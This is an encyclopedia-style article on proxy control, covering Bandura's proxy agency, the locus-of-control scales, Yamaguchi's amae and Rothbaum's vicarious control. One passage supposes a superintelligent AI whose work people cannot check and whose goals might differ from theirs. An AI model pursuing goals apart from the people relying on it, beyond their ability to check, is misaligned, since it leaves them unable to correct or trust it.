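# Proxy control: relying on powerful others to act for oneself

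## What proxy control means

Proxy control is getting a desired outcome by having someone more capable act for one's benefit. The proxy may be a doctor, a lawyer, a patron, a government or, for believers, a god. The person the proxy acts for is called the principal. "Proxy control" is one of more than 100 terms for control and related concepts that Skinner (1996) sorted in *A guide to constructs of control*. Theorists disagree about whether it is a form of control or a way of managing without control.

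Suppose a landlord refuses to return a tenant's deposit. The tenant has a good claim, but she does not know the law and the landlord has a solicitor, so she hires a lawyer of her own, who wins the case. The outcome depended on her, because the landlord would have kept the deposit if she had not hired the lawyer, and she could have dropped the claim at any point. But the lawyer did the work, and she did not choose the arguments and could not have told a good one from a bad one. With a lazier lawyer, she would probably have lost without ever learning why. Much of the disagreement about proxy control is over how much weight to give the tenant's power to start and stop the case, and how much to give her dependence on the lawyer.

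In *Agency*, the psychologist Bandura defines agency as the human capability to influence one's own functioning and the course of events by one's actions. People exercise it in three modes. In individual agency, they act on what they can affect directly, as the tenant would have done by reading up on deposit law and arguing the case herself. In proxy agency (Bandura's later name for proxy control), they influence other people who have the resources, knowledge and means to get them what they want, as the tenant did by hiring a lawyer. In collective agency, they pool their knowledge and resources and act together, as when all the tenants in a building keep a shared record of the landlord's deductions and confront him as a group. In practice, people combine these modes, as when a tenants' group hires a lawyer.

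Bandura's definition requires a person to influence the proxy. Suppose the tenant's uncle hears about the deposit from a neighbour, happens to know the landlord, and talks to him, and the landlord returns the money. This is proxy control in the broad sense, because someone more capable has acted for her benefit. But she influenced nobody, so by Bandura's definition she exercised no agency. Bandura also held that proxy control has drawbacks even for people who do influence their proxies.

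Skinner's framework, which separates the agents of control from its means and ends, gives another way to state the puzzle. The end here is the returned deposit, but the lawyer could be either a means or an agent. If the lawyer is a means, as a law book would be, then the tenant is the agent and she won her case. If the lawyer is the agent, the tenant looks more like a bystander with a stake in the result.

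### Perceived control, actual control and self-efficacy

All of this concerns actual control, meaning whether the outcome would have been different if the principal had acted differently. Psychologists have mostly studied perceived control, which is a person's belief that she can bring about the outcomes she wants, whether or not the belief is true. The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* divides this belief into contingency (the outcome is controllable) and competence (I am capable of producing it). Perceived control can be higher or lower than actual control. A client who phones her lawyer every day with suggestions that he ignores has less control than she thinks, while one who doesn't know she could settle the case with a single instruction has more control than she thinks.

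Self-efficacy, a narrower concept, is Bandura's term for a person's belief that they can carry out the actions a situation requires. Haidt and Rodin (1999) explain in *Control and Efficacy as Interdisciplinary Bridges* that someone can be sure an outcome depends on a certain behaviour and still doubt their ability to do it. Bandura therefore measures self-efficacy task by task. In a typical assessment, participants rate their confidence that they could perform a series of increasingly difficult actions, from looking at a spider to letting one walk up their arm.

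The tenant's self-efficacy for litigation is low, and rightly so. But she may have high self-efficacy for finding and instructing a lawyer, and she may also be quite confident that she will get her deposit back. Whether she then has high perceived control depends on whether "capable of producing it" includes producing it through somebody else. How a researcher words the question will therefore determine whether she is recorded as feeling in control.

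Psychologists link perceived control to wellbeing because people who have more of it tend to be healthier and less distressed, and because some experiments suggest that the belief itself helps. In a 1972 experiment by Glass and Singer, which Haidt and Rodin describe, one group heard loud bursts of noise but believed they could stop them with a button. None of them pressed it, yet they found the noise less unpleasant and were less prone to helplessness on later tasks that required persistence. Haidt and Rodin also cite evidence that people of low social status who have a strong sense of control are about as healthy as people of higher status, although this correlation doesn't show which causes which.

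People do not always want control, though. Haidt and Rodin note that people want it less when they believe they lack the information to decide well, and that giving a patient responsibility for a medical decision can add to the patient's stress. People look for a proxy under roughly these conditions.

Getting an outcome is also different from having a say in how one gets it. The sociologists Kohn and Schooler, whose work Haidt and Rodin summarise, studied 3,100 employed American men in 1964 and interviewed a quarter of them again ten years later. The men who felt most powerless and estranged had simple, routine jobs and were closely supervised. Owning the business or ranking high in it made little difference beyond giving men more freedom to direct their own work. If something similar holds outside the workplace, a principal who gets the result but hands over every decision may miss part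 of what people value in control. That is a stretch from the data, because a man whose boss watches him all day is in a different position from a tenant who sees her lawyer twice.

### Why early research counted reliance as a lack of control

The study of perceived control began with a framework that had little room for proxy control. Infurna and Reich, in *Perceived Control*, trace the field largely to a 1966 paper on locus of control by the American psychologist Julian Rotter. People with an internal locus expect what happens to them to depend on their own behaviour, while people with an external locus expect it to depend on luck, chance, fate or powerful others. Rotter's scale has 23 items, and respondents choose between two statements on each. In one item, which Halpert and Hill (2011) reproduce in *28 Measures of Locus of Control*, they choose between blaming wars on people's lack of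 interest in politics and saying that there will always be wars, however hard people try to prevent them.

A scale that runs from internal to external control treats everything other than the respondent's own actions as external. A tenant who says she got her money because she had a good lawyer and one who says she got it because she drew a lenient judge would both be classed as external.

The politics of the period probably made this seem more natural than it does now. Haidt and Rodin point out that the idea of locus of control suited the civil rights era. The Coleman report of 1966, a study of American schooling, found few differences between Black and White children in how much they valued achievement, but apparent differences in their locus of control. Haidt and Rodin's interpretation is that unresponsive social, political and economic structures had taught Black Americans to expect that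 outcomes lay outside their control. "Someone powerful decides what happens to me" is a fair description of having no control when the powerful others are institutions that do not respond to the people who depend on them, but it describes the situation of a patient with a good doctor much less well.

Research on learned helplessness encouraged the same view. In 1967 Seligman and Maier argued that dogs given electric shocks they could not stop had learned that nothing they did mattered, which would explain why they later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided by escaping. Researchers then looked for similar effects in people. In *Changing the World and Changing the Self*, Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982) argued that helplessness theorists and locus-of-control theorists both equated control with the ability to change one's environment. Both therefore took passive or submissive behaviour,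 especially in people who attributed outcomes to powerful others, as a sign that those people had given up on control. As Rothbaum and colleagues describe it, Roth and Bootzin even counted going to get the experimenter as helplessness in a 1974 study, in contrast to more independent action. Yet a participant who goes to get the experimenter is using proxy control on a small scale, by asking someone they know can fix the problem. Rothbaum and colleagues objected for a different reason. They argued that people can also draw a sense of control from identifying with someone powerful, which they called vicarious control.

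### Levenson's "powerful others"

Hanna Levenson's 1973 scale partly repaired the framework by splitting the external end in two, giving respondents separate scores for internality, powerful others and chance. Respondents rate how far they agree with each of 24 statements, eight for each score, instead of choosing between paired statements. This makes the three scores more independent of one another, since a respondent can agree both that she worked hard for what she has and that powerful people determine much of what happens to her. According to Hopkins (2000), in *Locus of Control and Overt Aggression in Secondary School Students*, Levenson warned that a high score shows only a stronger expectation that control lies in a particular source.

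The split seems to reflect a real difference. *The Levenson locus of control scales*, a statistical evaluation, found that a three-factor model fitted people's answers well. It also found that only the chance score reliably predicted later depressive symptoms, a first hint that believing in powerful others and believing in luck may have different consequences. However, Halpert and Hill list studies in which high powerful-others scores went with stress and passive coping, and one in which people with social phobia or major depression scored higher than healthy controls.

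The scale doesn't measure whether the powerful other is on the respondent's side. A patient whose surgeon is devoted to her and a prisoner whose guard hates him could both agree strongly with the statement "My life is chiefly controlled by powerful others" and get the same score. Hopkins, paraphrasing Levenson, defines a powerful other as any person or organisation that the respondent feels has control over outcomes in his or her life, with no mention of good or ill will. Halpert and Hill give political leaders, parents and God as examples. None of the statements describes a powerful person who takes the respondent's side, and those that do suggest a relationship usually suggest a tense one. One concerns the respondent's interests when they conflict with those of strong pressure groups, and another concerns the friends she would fail to make if important people decided that they disliked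 her.

One of the statements is about getting what one wants by pleasing the people above, and another is about making one's plans fit the desires of people who have power over one. Agreeing with either raises the powerful-others score, so it counts as external. But someone who agrees with the first believes that the outcome depends on her own actions in pleasing people, and that belief was Rotter's test for an internal locus. She is describing a rather grudging form of proxy control.

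This gap makes the correlations hard to interpret. If people with high powerful-others scores are more anxious, that might be because relying on others is bad for them, or because many of them have bosses, parents or officials who treat them badly. Levenson and Miller, in *Multidimensional locus of control in sociopolitical activists of conservative and liberal ideologies*, found that belief in powerful others went with more activism among liberal students and less among conservative ones. One explanation is that the liberals saw the people in power as opponents to fight, while the conservatives were content to leave matters to them. That is a guess, and the samples were small (98 men in one study, 66 women across two others), but the result suggests that the same belief can lead to opposite behaviour depending on who people think the powerful are. The problem carried over into medicine.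 *Development of the Multidimensional Health Locus of Control (MHLC) Scales* (1978) presents questionnaires with the same three-way split for beliefs about health, where the obvious powerful other is a doctor, whose job is to help the patient.

### Three questions that divide the views

The main views of when relying on a proxy counts as control differ on whether a person must be able to influence the proxy, whether the proxy must share the person's aims, and whether feeling in control is enough.

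The answers agree in the tenant's case, because she could dismiss her lawyer, the lawyer wanted her to win, and she felt reasonably in charge throughout. They disagree about a ruler who provides generously for his subjects, wants for them what they want for themselves, and accepts no petitions. Someone who thinks control requires influence will conclude that the subjects have none, however well they live. Someone who cares about whether people's lives go as they would choose may conclude that the subjects have a lot of control. The reverse case is a corrupt official who does what a client pays him to do. The client has influence, but the official does not care about the client and will work for the other side tomorrow if it pays more.

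The question about feelings arises for both of these. A man may be certain that a patron is looking after his interests when the patron has forgotten him. Glass and Singer's result gives some reason to think that his confidence could still make his life less stressful, but it would not get him the job he believes the patron is arranging. So a theorist interested mainly in stress and one interested mainly in who gets what can agree on all the facts about this man and still disagree about whether he has proxy control.

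All three questions get harder to answer as the gap in ability between principal and proxy widens. The tenant cannot judge most of her lawyer's work, but she can read the court's decision, pay for a second opinion or switch to another firm. The extreme case is a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field. People who deferred to one might have no way to check its work and nobody better to ask, and its goals might differ from theirs.

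## The view that relying on others is control only if one can influence them

Bandura (1982), in *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, requires that people have "some influence" over those they rely on, but does not say how much is enough. By this definition, the subjects of a generous ruler who accepts no petitions have no proxy control, because they cannot influence him. Bandura also thinks that people who gain the security of a proxy lose some of their own ability to act. Susumu Yamaguchi, a social psychologist at the University of Tokyo, gave a more favourable account in a chapter of Matsumoto's *The Handbook of Culture and Psychology* (2001), arguing that the person who asks for help is usually the one in control.

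### What a proxy saves and what it costs

Experiments on control usually let participants stop something unpleasant with a simple response that takes no skill and carries no risk. Under those conditions, people clearly prefer to have control. Bandura points out that control outside the laboratory is often hard work, because people need long hours to learn a skill and have to keep learning as technology and society change. Control also brings responsibility. A company president has a great deal of power but must answer for decisions that can affect many people, and Bandura thinks few would seek such positions without the rewards and privileges attached.

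A shopkeeper who hires a bookkeeper doesn't have to learn the tax rules or keep up with changes to them, and she worries less about getting a figure wrong. But Bandura says she also restricts her own efficacy and accepts a "vulnerable security" that depends on someone else's competence and favour. A loyal bookkeeper may still be careless, and an excellent one may drop her for a bigger client just before a deadline. She will notice at once if he leaves, but she may not notice careless work until the tax office writes to her.

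Bandura also describes a cycle in which people who doubt their abilities depend on proxies and so get fewer chances to build the skills they lack. He cites experiments in which people who believed they were less skilled readily let someone else deal with a threat. The doubts that start the cycle may be unfounded. Bandura also cites the psychologist Ellen Langer's finding that people did worse at tasks they were good at when they had a subordinate role or an inferior label. If clients and patients feel like subordinates, relying on an expert could hurt their performance before any skill fades, though Langer's findings don't show this directly. Whether reliance does erode skill is a separate empirical question.

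Bandura saw something similar in whole societies. Most people depend on technologies they don't understand, and therefore on the specialists who run them. Bureaucracies also make it hard to find out who is responsible for what. He thought most people grudgingly hand over control to specialists and officials, and that the less they use the influence they have, the more control they give up. This last claim is more doubtful. A voter who stays at home can still vote next time, and Bandura accepts that people can feel calmer from knowing that they could act. But officials who never hear from someone may stop considering her wishes, and her influence then shrinks.

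Self-doubt and an unresponsive environment can both make people give up, but Bandura points out that they need different remedies. A patient who is too shy to question her doctor might benefit from practice or from bringing a friend. A patient who asks good questions and gets no answers needs another doctor or a complaints procedure that works, rather than more confidence. Bandura therefore distinguishes control over outcomes from control over the social systems that determine them.

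### Acting for oneself and getting help as substitutes

Milyavsky, Kruglanski and colleagues (2022), in *People Who Need People (and Some Who Think They Don't)*, propose a more general version of the trade-off. They treat personal agency (one's own ability to reach a goal) and social assistance (help from other people) as substitutes for reaching the same goal. When one seems more effective, people rely on it more and on the other less. On this account, someone who feels capable would value other people less and be less inclined to take their advice. Someone with dependable help would make less effort and might, over time, develop a weaker sense of her own agency.

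Some of the reviewed evidence fits this view well. People who know more about a subject discount advice more heavily. In rope-pulling experiments, people pull less hard in a group than alone. People also slack off more when their teammates seem capable and less when the goal seems hard to reach, as one would expect if they were working out how much of their own effort the task still needed. Being able to slack off unseen could explain why people pull less hard in a group, but it doesn't obviously explain these differences. In another study, people whose spouses gave them unsolicited help with an activity enjoyed it less, gave up sooner and did worse.

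Milyavsky and colleagues distinguish this kind of help from encouragement. A parent who is available but steps in only when necessary tends to make a child more willing to explore, while children of overprotective parents more often have an external locus of control. (The evidence on overprotective parents is correlational, so parents may also protect timid children more.) By this reasoning, a bookkeeper could strengthen the shopkeeper's agency by teaching her to read her accounts, but would weaken it by taking them away.

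Other parts of the evidence are much weaker. The review treats the small share of women among the world's prisoners as evidence that physically stronger people follow rules less, but men and women differ in many ways besides strength. It also relies on priming studies, in which experimenters remind people of money, power or God and look for small changes in behaviour. Such studies have often failed to replicate.

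The theory also applies only when agency and assistance serve the same goal and no other goal is involved. People in very cohesive groups often don't slack off at all, which Milyavsky and colleagues explain by saying that they also want to be good members of the group. That may well be true, but one can usually find some further goal after the fact, so the theory is hard to refute with cases from ordinary life.

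Proxy control is also hard to place in this scheme. Milyavsky and colleagues count money and power as sources of personal agency, yet money and power work largely by getting other people to act. They count calling a garage to fix one's car as social assistance. The shopkeeper who pays a bookkeeper therefore seems to be using personal agency and social assistance at once. If so, evidence that rich people ask for fewer favours does little to show that they rely on others less, since they may just pay for the help.

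Their theory softens Bandura's cycle in one respect. They note that a person whose spouse handles the finances may put the effort she saves into something else and become good at that. The shopkeeper may never learn bookkeeping but may become a better buyer of stock. Relying on someone else leaves her less skilled in one area, but whether she is less capable overall depends on what she does with the time she saves.

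### Yamaguchi's four strategies

Yamaguchi thinks psychologists treat personal control, in which people act for themselves, as the standard case partly because Western cultures value autonomy. He therefore borrows a definition of control, "causing an intended event", that doesn't specify who has to act. A man whose car has broken down may cause the intended repair whether he fixes the car himself, takes it to a dealer, or works on it with family or friends.

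Yamaguchi adds a fourth possibility, in which a person acts but hides the fact. His example is a master of *rakugo* (Japanese comic storytelling) whose disciple is singing too loudly. The master remarks on how well he sings. The disciple is proud for a moment, and then he realises what the master meant. Nobody has given an order, and the disciple keeps his dignity. In his handbook chapter, Yamaguchi predicts how each strategy will affect people's sense of autonomy and their relations with others:

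| Strategy | Who acts | Likely effect on autonomy | Likely effect on harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct personal control | The person, openly | Positive | Neutral or negative |
| Indirect personal control | The person, covertly | Negative | Positive |
| Proxy control | Someone else | Negative | Positive |
| Collective control | A group the person belongs to | Negative | Positive |

He expects people who care more about autonomy to prefer direct control, and people who care more about harmony to prefer the other three. He associates the first group with North America and the second with East Asia, though he suggests that differences between cultures and between men and women may be due to individuals' values.

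Yamaguchi acknowledges that the evidence is scarce. One study he cites found that Malaysian students scored higher than both German and North American students on a measure of control through powerful others. In another, Thai children reported more than twice as much covert coping as American children. These results fit his predictions about which strategies people prefer, but neither study tested whether the strategies have the effects in the table. The prediction about harmony also seems to fit favours better than purchases, since taking a car to a dealer doesn't obviously help anyone's relationships.

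An experiment by Yamaguchi, Gelfand and colleagues shows that perceived control can depend on who acts, even when actual control stays the same. Participants were told that the sum of four lottery numbers would decide whether they had to take a bitter drink. Some drew all four tickets, while others believed that they and three partners would draw one each. The odds were identical. Japanese participants and American women thought they were less likely to get the drink when the group drew the tickets, while American men thought they were less likely to get it when they drew alone. People may therefore feel more in control when others share in the action, although the experiment tested acting alongside others, not asking someone more powerful to act.

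### Amae and the person who asks

Yamaguchi thinks proxy control matters most to people who cannot get what they want directly. A child who cannot afford an expensive toy can ask her parents for it, and a junior employee who has no chance to negotiate his promotion with the chief executive can ask his boss to speak for him. Both need to know whom to approach and how to persuade that person.

His main example is *amae*, which means presuming on a close relationship to have an inappropriate request granted. In *Further Clarifications of the Concept of Amae*, Yamaguchi (2004) describes a ten-year-old boy who wants his mother to dress him. He is old enough to dress himself, so the request is inappropriate, but he presumes she will indulge him because she is his mother. If he had a broken arm, the same request would be reasonable and therefore not amae.

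Yamaguchi and his colleagues tested this definition with 20 short stories in which someone does or asks for something inappropriate. When the character presumed that the other person would accept it, 87% of participants called the behaviour amae. The figure was 59% when the story gave no information about this, and 42% when the character did not presume acceptance. So the presumption makes a large difference to how people use the word. But since 42% used the word without it, it doesn't seem to be strictly necessary, although Yamaguchi's definition requires it.

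Kim and Yamaguchi also asked more than 1,000 Japanese people, including school pupils, college students and other adults, open-ended questions about amae. Respondents associated it with love, acceptance and trust, but also with dependency, selfishness and childishness. They thought that allowing amae could bring people closer and benefit both sides, but could also keep the person who asks immature and make trouble for the person who gives. They accepted it only in certain situations. Yamaguchi gives no percentages for these answers, so it isn't clear how common each view was. The survey records what people believe about amae, which is weaker evidence than a study of what happens to people who practise it.

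Yamaguchi argues that amae differs from dependence. In his view, dependent people give up control and come under the influence of whoever they depend on, while people who succeed at amae bring someone more powerful under their own control. His respondents do not seem to have distinguished the two as sharply, since they associated amae with dependency, among other things.

### Where Yamaguchi departs from Bandura

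Yamaguchi agrees with Bandura about many of the drawbacks of proxy control. He cites Bandura's cycle and accepts that proxy control does nothing for a person's belief that she could reach the goal herself. But he thinks Bandura overlooks the skill in managing relationships that she needs to find the right patron and persuade him to help. Success can make her more confident in that skill. The patron may also benefit, because her request shows that she trusts him. Bandura describes this reliance as a vulnerable security, while Yamaguchi sees it partly as a relationship that both sides have reason to value.

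Some evidence suggests that a related social skill matters to wellbeing. Korean high school students who were more confident in their ability to maintain good relationships were also more satisfied with their lives and less stressed. However, the study's scale measured confidence about getting along with people, and someone can get along well with others without ever persuading them to do her a favour.

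Yamaguchi's larger claim is that in proxy control "the situation is typically under the requester's control rather than that of the benefactor". The requester knows what she wants and uses her social skills to get it, so he describes her as the real, though hidden, agent. This is hard to reconcile with his own table, which lists the agent in proxy control as someone other than the requester. He seems to mean that the benefactor is the agent who carries out the action, while the requester is the agent who gets the benefactor to do it.

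But the benefactor can often refuse. If an employee asks his boss to support his promotion and the boss says no, the employee has controlled only whether the question was raised. Yamaguchi in effect concedes this in his 2004 paper when he writes that the benefactor is under the requester's control as far as he accepts the request. This is a large qualification, because if one counts only the requests that succeed, the person asking will always appear to have been in control.

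Refusal is not always so easy. A mother who turns her son away may feel guilty, and a boss who refuses an old friend may damage the friendship, so the person asking has some hold over the other. How much depends partly on the benefactor's character. *Japanese Children's Amae and Mothers' Attachment Status* compared mothers with secure and insecure attachments. Both groups gave similar accounts of how often and when their children engaged in amae, but in their own words, secure mothers described it as more affectionate and insecure mothers as more manipulative. The study did not measure how often mothers gave in, but a child whose mother sees his requests as manipulation probably has less success with them.

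### Responsiveness to requests

The dispute is easier to settle with a measure of how much influence a person has, and research on learned helplessness suggests one. In the original theory, which Bandura summarises, people become helpless when an outcome is equally likely whether or not they respond (response-outcome independence). The more a response changes the likelihood of the outcome, the more influence the person has.

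For proxy control, the relevant response is a request. Responsiveness to requests is the chance of an outcome when the principal asks for it, minus its chance when she does not ask:

responsiveness = P(outcome, if she asks) − P(outcome, if she does not ask)

Two examples with invented numbers show how proxies can differ in responsiveness. A woman is owed money. If she asks a lawyer to recover it, she has a 0.7 chance of getting it back, and if she doesn't, she has a 0.1 chance, because the debtor might pay anyway. The lawyer's responsiveness is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. A second woman has a guardian who manages her affairs and gives her whatever he thinks best for her. He thinks she should have the money, and she has a 0.9 chance of getting it whether she asks or not. His responsiveness is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

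The guardian gives the woman better outcomes but no control. Of 100 women with such a guardian, about 90 would get their money, compared with about 70 of 100 who asked the lawyer. Someone who cared only about the money should prefer the guardian. The difference matters if the woman changes her mind, perhaps because she decides that the debtor is too poor to pay and would rather let the matter go. If she relies on the lawyer, she can choose not to ask, and the debtor will probably keep the money. With the guardian, she still has a 0.9 chance of receiving it, whatever she wants.

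A high rate of granted requests can also overstate a person's influence. A boy who asks for a bicycle that his parents have already bought for his birthday will get it, but his request made no difference. Responsiveness can even be negative. An official who resents pressure might grant permits to half of the people who wait quietly and a fifth of those who ask, which gives a responsiveness of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. An applicant who knows this still has some influence, because she can improve her chances by keeping quiet. If she doesn't know it, she may ask in order to gain control and lower her chances instead.

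Both of Bandura's worries about proxies affect the first number in the formula, the chance of success when the client asks. A lawyer who is incompetent or has lost interest in the client lowers that chance. It is also lower if the client lacks the social skills, discussed by Yamaguchi, to ask well. However, the measure covers only whether the proxy produces the outcome, not whether the client can affect how the proxy does it.

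By this measure, amae can give the person asking real influence, even though the benefactor can easily refuse. Because the request is inappropriate, the benefactor would seldom grant the favour unprompted. The mother of a healthy ten-year-old, for example, would almost never dress him unless he asked. If she usually gives in when he does ask, he has real influence over her. Yamaguchi's claim is therefore plausible for indulgent relationships. To show that it holds typically, researchers would have to record how often such requests fail and how often benefactors would have done the same thing without being asked.

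## The view that siding with a powerful other gives a sense of control

A football supporter cannot make her team win by asking, yet she may feel powerful for days after a victory. Rothbaum and colleagues argue that people who cannot change what happens to them often keep a sense of control by mentally aligning themselves with someone who can.

### Changing the world and changing oneself

Rothbaum and colleagues distinguish primary control, which is changing the world to fit oneself, from secondary control, which is changing oneself to fit the world. A runner with a damaged knee uses primary control when she has surgery and does her exercises, and secondary control when she stops hoping to race again and learns to enjoy walking. Most people do some of both, and Rothbaum and colleagues define good adjustment as knowing when to use each and how to combine them. They chose the word "secondary"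 partly because they think people usually turn to secondary control after primary control has failed, though they admit that the evidence for this order is far from clear-cut.

Rothbaum and colleagues reason that if people value control very highly, they should rarely stop looking for it, and someone who seems to have given up may only have changed methods. They therefore look for signs of effort in people who seem passive. In a 1971 experiment by Mettee, participants first failed, then did well on a test, and then had a chance to change their answers on it. Those who expected an interview that would very likely confirm their earlier failure were more inclined to change correct answers to wrong ones than those who expected no more feedback. Those who were certain that the feedback would confirm their failure left their correct answers alone.

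Someone who had stopped caring would have no reason to behave differently in these cases. Rothbaum and colleagues favour the explanation that the participants were protecting themselves against disappointment, because doing well would have raised hopes that they might then lose in the interview. When failure was certain, they had no such hopes and so did not need this protection.

Avoiding disappointment is one of four kinds of secondary control in the model. Each has a primary counterpart, in which the person is still trying to change the world:

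| Kind of control | Primary form | Secondary form |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Predicting events in order to succeed | Predicting events in order to avoid disappointment |
| Illusory | Trying to influence chance | Feeling allied with luck |
| Vicarious | Manipulating or imitating powerful people | Feeling joined to powerful people |
| Interpretive | Understanding a problem in order to solve it | Understanding a problem in order to accept it |

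Proxy control in Bandura's sense is close to the primary form of vicarious control. The tenant who hires a lawyer and the boy who charms his mother into dressing him both get a more powerful person to change their situation for them. Rothbaum and colleagues focus mostly on the secondary form, which is what "vicarious control" means from here on. In this form, a person identifies with someone powerful, who need not do anything for them.

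### How submission could give a share in power

Suppose a man has spent a year failing to find work and joins a political movement with a strong leader. In Rothbaum and colleagues' account, his failures have taught him to expect little from his own efforts, and he now thinks that powerful people decide how things turn out. He identifies with the leader, adopting the leader's opinions and coming to see himself as one of the leader's people. He also submits to the leader, because he can share in the leader's victories only if he belongs to the leader's side. When the leader wins an election, the man feels that he has won too, even though he still has no job.

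The man also has to stay submissive to keep the feeling of control. Rothbaum and colleagues think this helps explain why some people go on submitting long after it has stopped doing them any obvious good. If he had joined the party to ask an official for a job, they would have counted his submission as primary control, because it would have been a means to an end.

Their own examples include a child who boasts that his father is stronger than another child's father, a cult member who relies entirely on the leader for his sense of control, and a very traditional housewife who draws a sense of power from her union with her husband. They also mention the pride that millions of Americans felt when the US hockey team won Olympic gold in 1980. They think religion shows vicarious control most clearly, as when people speak of gaining strength through the Lord. (Psychologists who study God-mediated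 control ask about something more active, the belief that one can meet life's problems by working together with God.)

These people have very different relationships with the powerful. The boy's father probably does protect him, the cult leader may be exploiting his follower, and the hockey players don't know the fan exists. These differences don't matter much to Rothbaum and colleagues, because they claim that people want the association for its own sake. They take this idea partly from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who wrote in 1958 that people who identify with someone want the relationship itself, whether or not it brings rewards or approval.

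Bandura also thought that people identify with others because they want power, but he leaned towards the view that they do it to get things. Rothbaum and colleagues respond with a 1967 study by Hetherington and Frankie that Bandura had cited. In it, children tended to copy the picture preferences of their more dominant parent even when it was clear that their parents would never find out, so they could not have been trying to please anyone at the time. But the study doesn't show that the children felt any more in control. They might have copied out of habit, because agreeing with the dominant parent usually brings rewards, or because they assumed that this parent also knew more about pictures.

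### Direct evidence and reinterpreted evidence

Rothbaum and colleagues reinterpreted studies that other researchers had carried out for other reasons, and ran no new experiments for the article. Almost none of the studies they used for vicarious control included a question about whether people felt in control.

The closest evidence concerns what makes people want to identify with someone. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1963) let children watch one adult who controlled rewards and another who competed for them. The children imitated the first adult more. So they were more drawn to power over rewards than to the enjoyment of them, as one would expect if people identify with others to share in their control. However, the study doesn't show what the children got out of imitating the adult.

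In a second group of studies, on self-awareness, people become more submissive when experimenters seat them in front of a mirror or camera, or play them recordings of their own voice. They also feel they have less choice and think less of themselves, especially after a failure. Rothbaum and colleagues suggest that the mirror reminds people that they are separate from anyone more powerful, and that they submit to reduce that separation. A simpler explanation is that people who have just been reminded of their faults are less willing to argue.

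Other experimenters instead made people feel less like separate individuals, for example by dressing them in uniforms or calling them by a group name. Participants then behaved with less inhibition, and in one study they reported being better able to "flow with the environment". In a 1979 experiment by Johnson and Downing, participants who had been made to feel this way gave a stranger stronger electric shocks when they wore robes like those of the Ku Klux Klan, and weaker shocks when they wore robes like a nurse's uniform. They were clearly responding to the role the clothes suggested, but they may not have been sharing in anybody's power, since a nurse's uniform is not an obvious sign of power.

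Rothbaum and colleagues acknowledge that the experimental evidence for vicarious control is "mostly indirect" and say that researchers need to ask people about it. Karabenick and Srull had already done some of this for luck. In 1978 they found that people with an external locus of control, unlike those with an internal one, thought a chance task measured their ability. There was no comparable finding about leaders or groups.

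One study that they cite for a different purpose seems to conflict with vicarious control. In 1976 Neufeld had all participants cope with a violent film by clearing their minds. Some believed they were relying on a method of their own, while others believed the experimenter had devised an effective one for them. The first group felt more confident. If leaning on a more capable person gave people a sense of control, we might expect the second group to feel at least as confident. But the participants had little reason to identify with an experimenter they had just met, so the result counts against a general benefit of relying on experts more than it counts against vicarious control.

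### Fromm on the escape into submission

Much of the theory of vicarious control comes from *Escape from Freedom* (1941) by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, whose argument Rothbaum and colleagues summarise at length. Fromm starts with the infant, who gradually separates from its caregiver. As the child becomes more independent, it gains freedom but also grows lonelier and loses the sense of power that came from being close to someone strong. Adults can find this combination unbearable, particularly if they lack the means to succeed on their own. They then try to get rid of their separate selves by merging with something larger, such as a person, an institution, a nation or God.

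Fromm used this idea to explain both neurosis and history. He thought the Reformation had stressed that individuals were wicked and powerless, and so needed to subordinate themselves to an outside power. He saw a similar escape in fascism, where people submitted to a new authority, and in capitalism, where they conformed compulsively to accepted patterns. Masochism was an extreme case. In Fromm's view, masochists belittle themselves in order to feel weak enough to need, and to deserve, a union with someone strong, not because they want to suffer.

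But Fromm wrote that this escape "can alleviate the suffering for a time but it does not eliminate it". A person who submits becomes more dependent and so more afraid of being powerless, which leads her to conform more and become more dependent still. Bandura's cycle is similar but depends on a lack of skill, whereas people in Fromm's could keep all their skills and still become more afraid to use them. Training might therefore be enough to break Bandura's cycle, but a follower caught in Fromm's would also need some reason to feel less alone.

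Rothbaum and colleagues use Fromm's cycle to explain why submission persists, but they are less pessimistic about it than he was. They think secondary control can be the better choice when a situation will not change, and they cite a study in which old people in institutions reported better adjustment if they attributed events to outside causes. That finding is a correlation, and good care may have given some residents more reason both to be content and to credit the staff. Rothbaum and colleagues also say that Fromm's claims need more research. The most useful test would follow people for some years after they joined a movement or a sect, because they could feel much better at first even if Fromm was right.

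### Feeling control over somebody else's hands

In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman tested whether people can feel some control over what another person does. A participant stood in front of a mirror in a smock, with her own arms hidden at her sides. A second person stood behind her, out of sight, and put gloved arms through sleeves at the shoulders of the smock, so that in the mirror they looked like the participant's arms. This helper followed recorded instructions, such as to wave hello with the right hand. Some participants heard the same instructions through headphones, and the others heard nothing.

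Participants then rated how much control they had felt over the arms and how much they had felt they were consciously willing them to move, on scales from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). In the first experiment, which had 33 participants, the two ratings together averaged 3.00 for those who heard the instructions and 2.05 for those who did not. Hearing the instructions accounted for about 19% of the variation in ratings. In the second, with 137 participants, the averages were 2.46 and 1.74. A third group in that experiment heard instructions that didn't match what the arms did and averaged 1.77, so the difference came from knowing what the arms would do, not just from hearing a voice.

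The third experiment varied when participants heard the instructions. Hearing them three seconds after the helper did had no effect, since the arms had usually finished moving by then. Participants who heard each instruction before or during the movement averaged 2.47, against 1.76 for those who heard it late or not at all. But much of this gap came from participants who heard the instructions three seconds early or moved their own hands while they listened. Participants in the condition that repeated the first two experiments averaged 2.02, against 1.82 for those who heard nothing. The effect is probably real but quite small, and it almost disappears in some conditions.

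In Wegner's account, people infer that they caused an action from three clues: they had a thought about it just beforehand, the thought matched the action, and nothing else was an obvious cause. The instructions supplied the first two clues. The third was missing because participants knew that somebody was standing behind them, and Wegner and colleagues think this kept the ratings low. They also assume that participants knew they could not control the arms and answered as if the question made sense.

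The participants had no influence over the arms, so people can feel slight control over something they don't influence at all. But no group's average reached the midpoint of the scale. No group actually controlled the arms, so the experiments can't show how much stronger the feeling would have been with real influence. *Schizotypy and the vicarious experience of agency* (Moore, Tang and Cioffi, 2020) describes a growing consensus that the sense of agency draws on both the body's own movement signals and clues from the situation. This fits the third experiment, in which participants who heard the instructions and made small matching movements gave the highest ratings (2.87).

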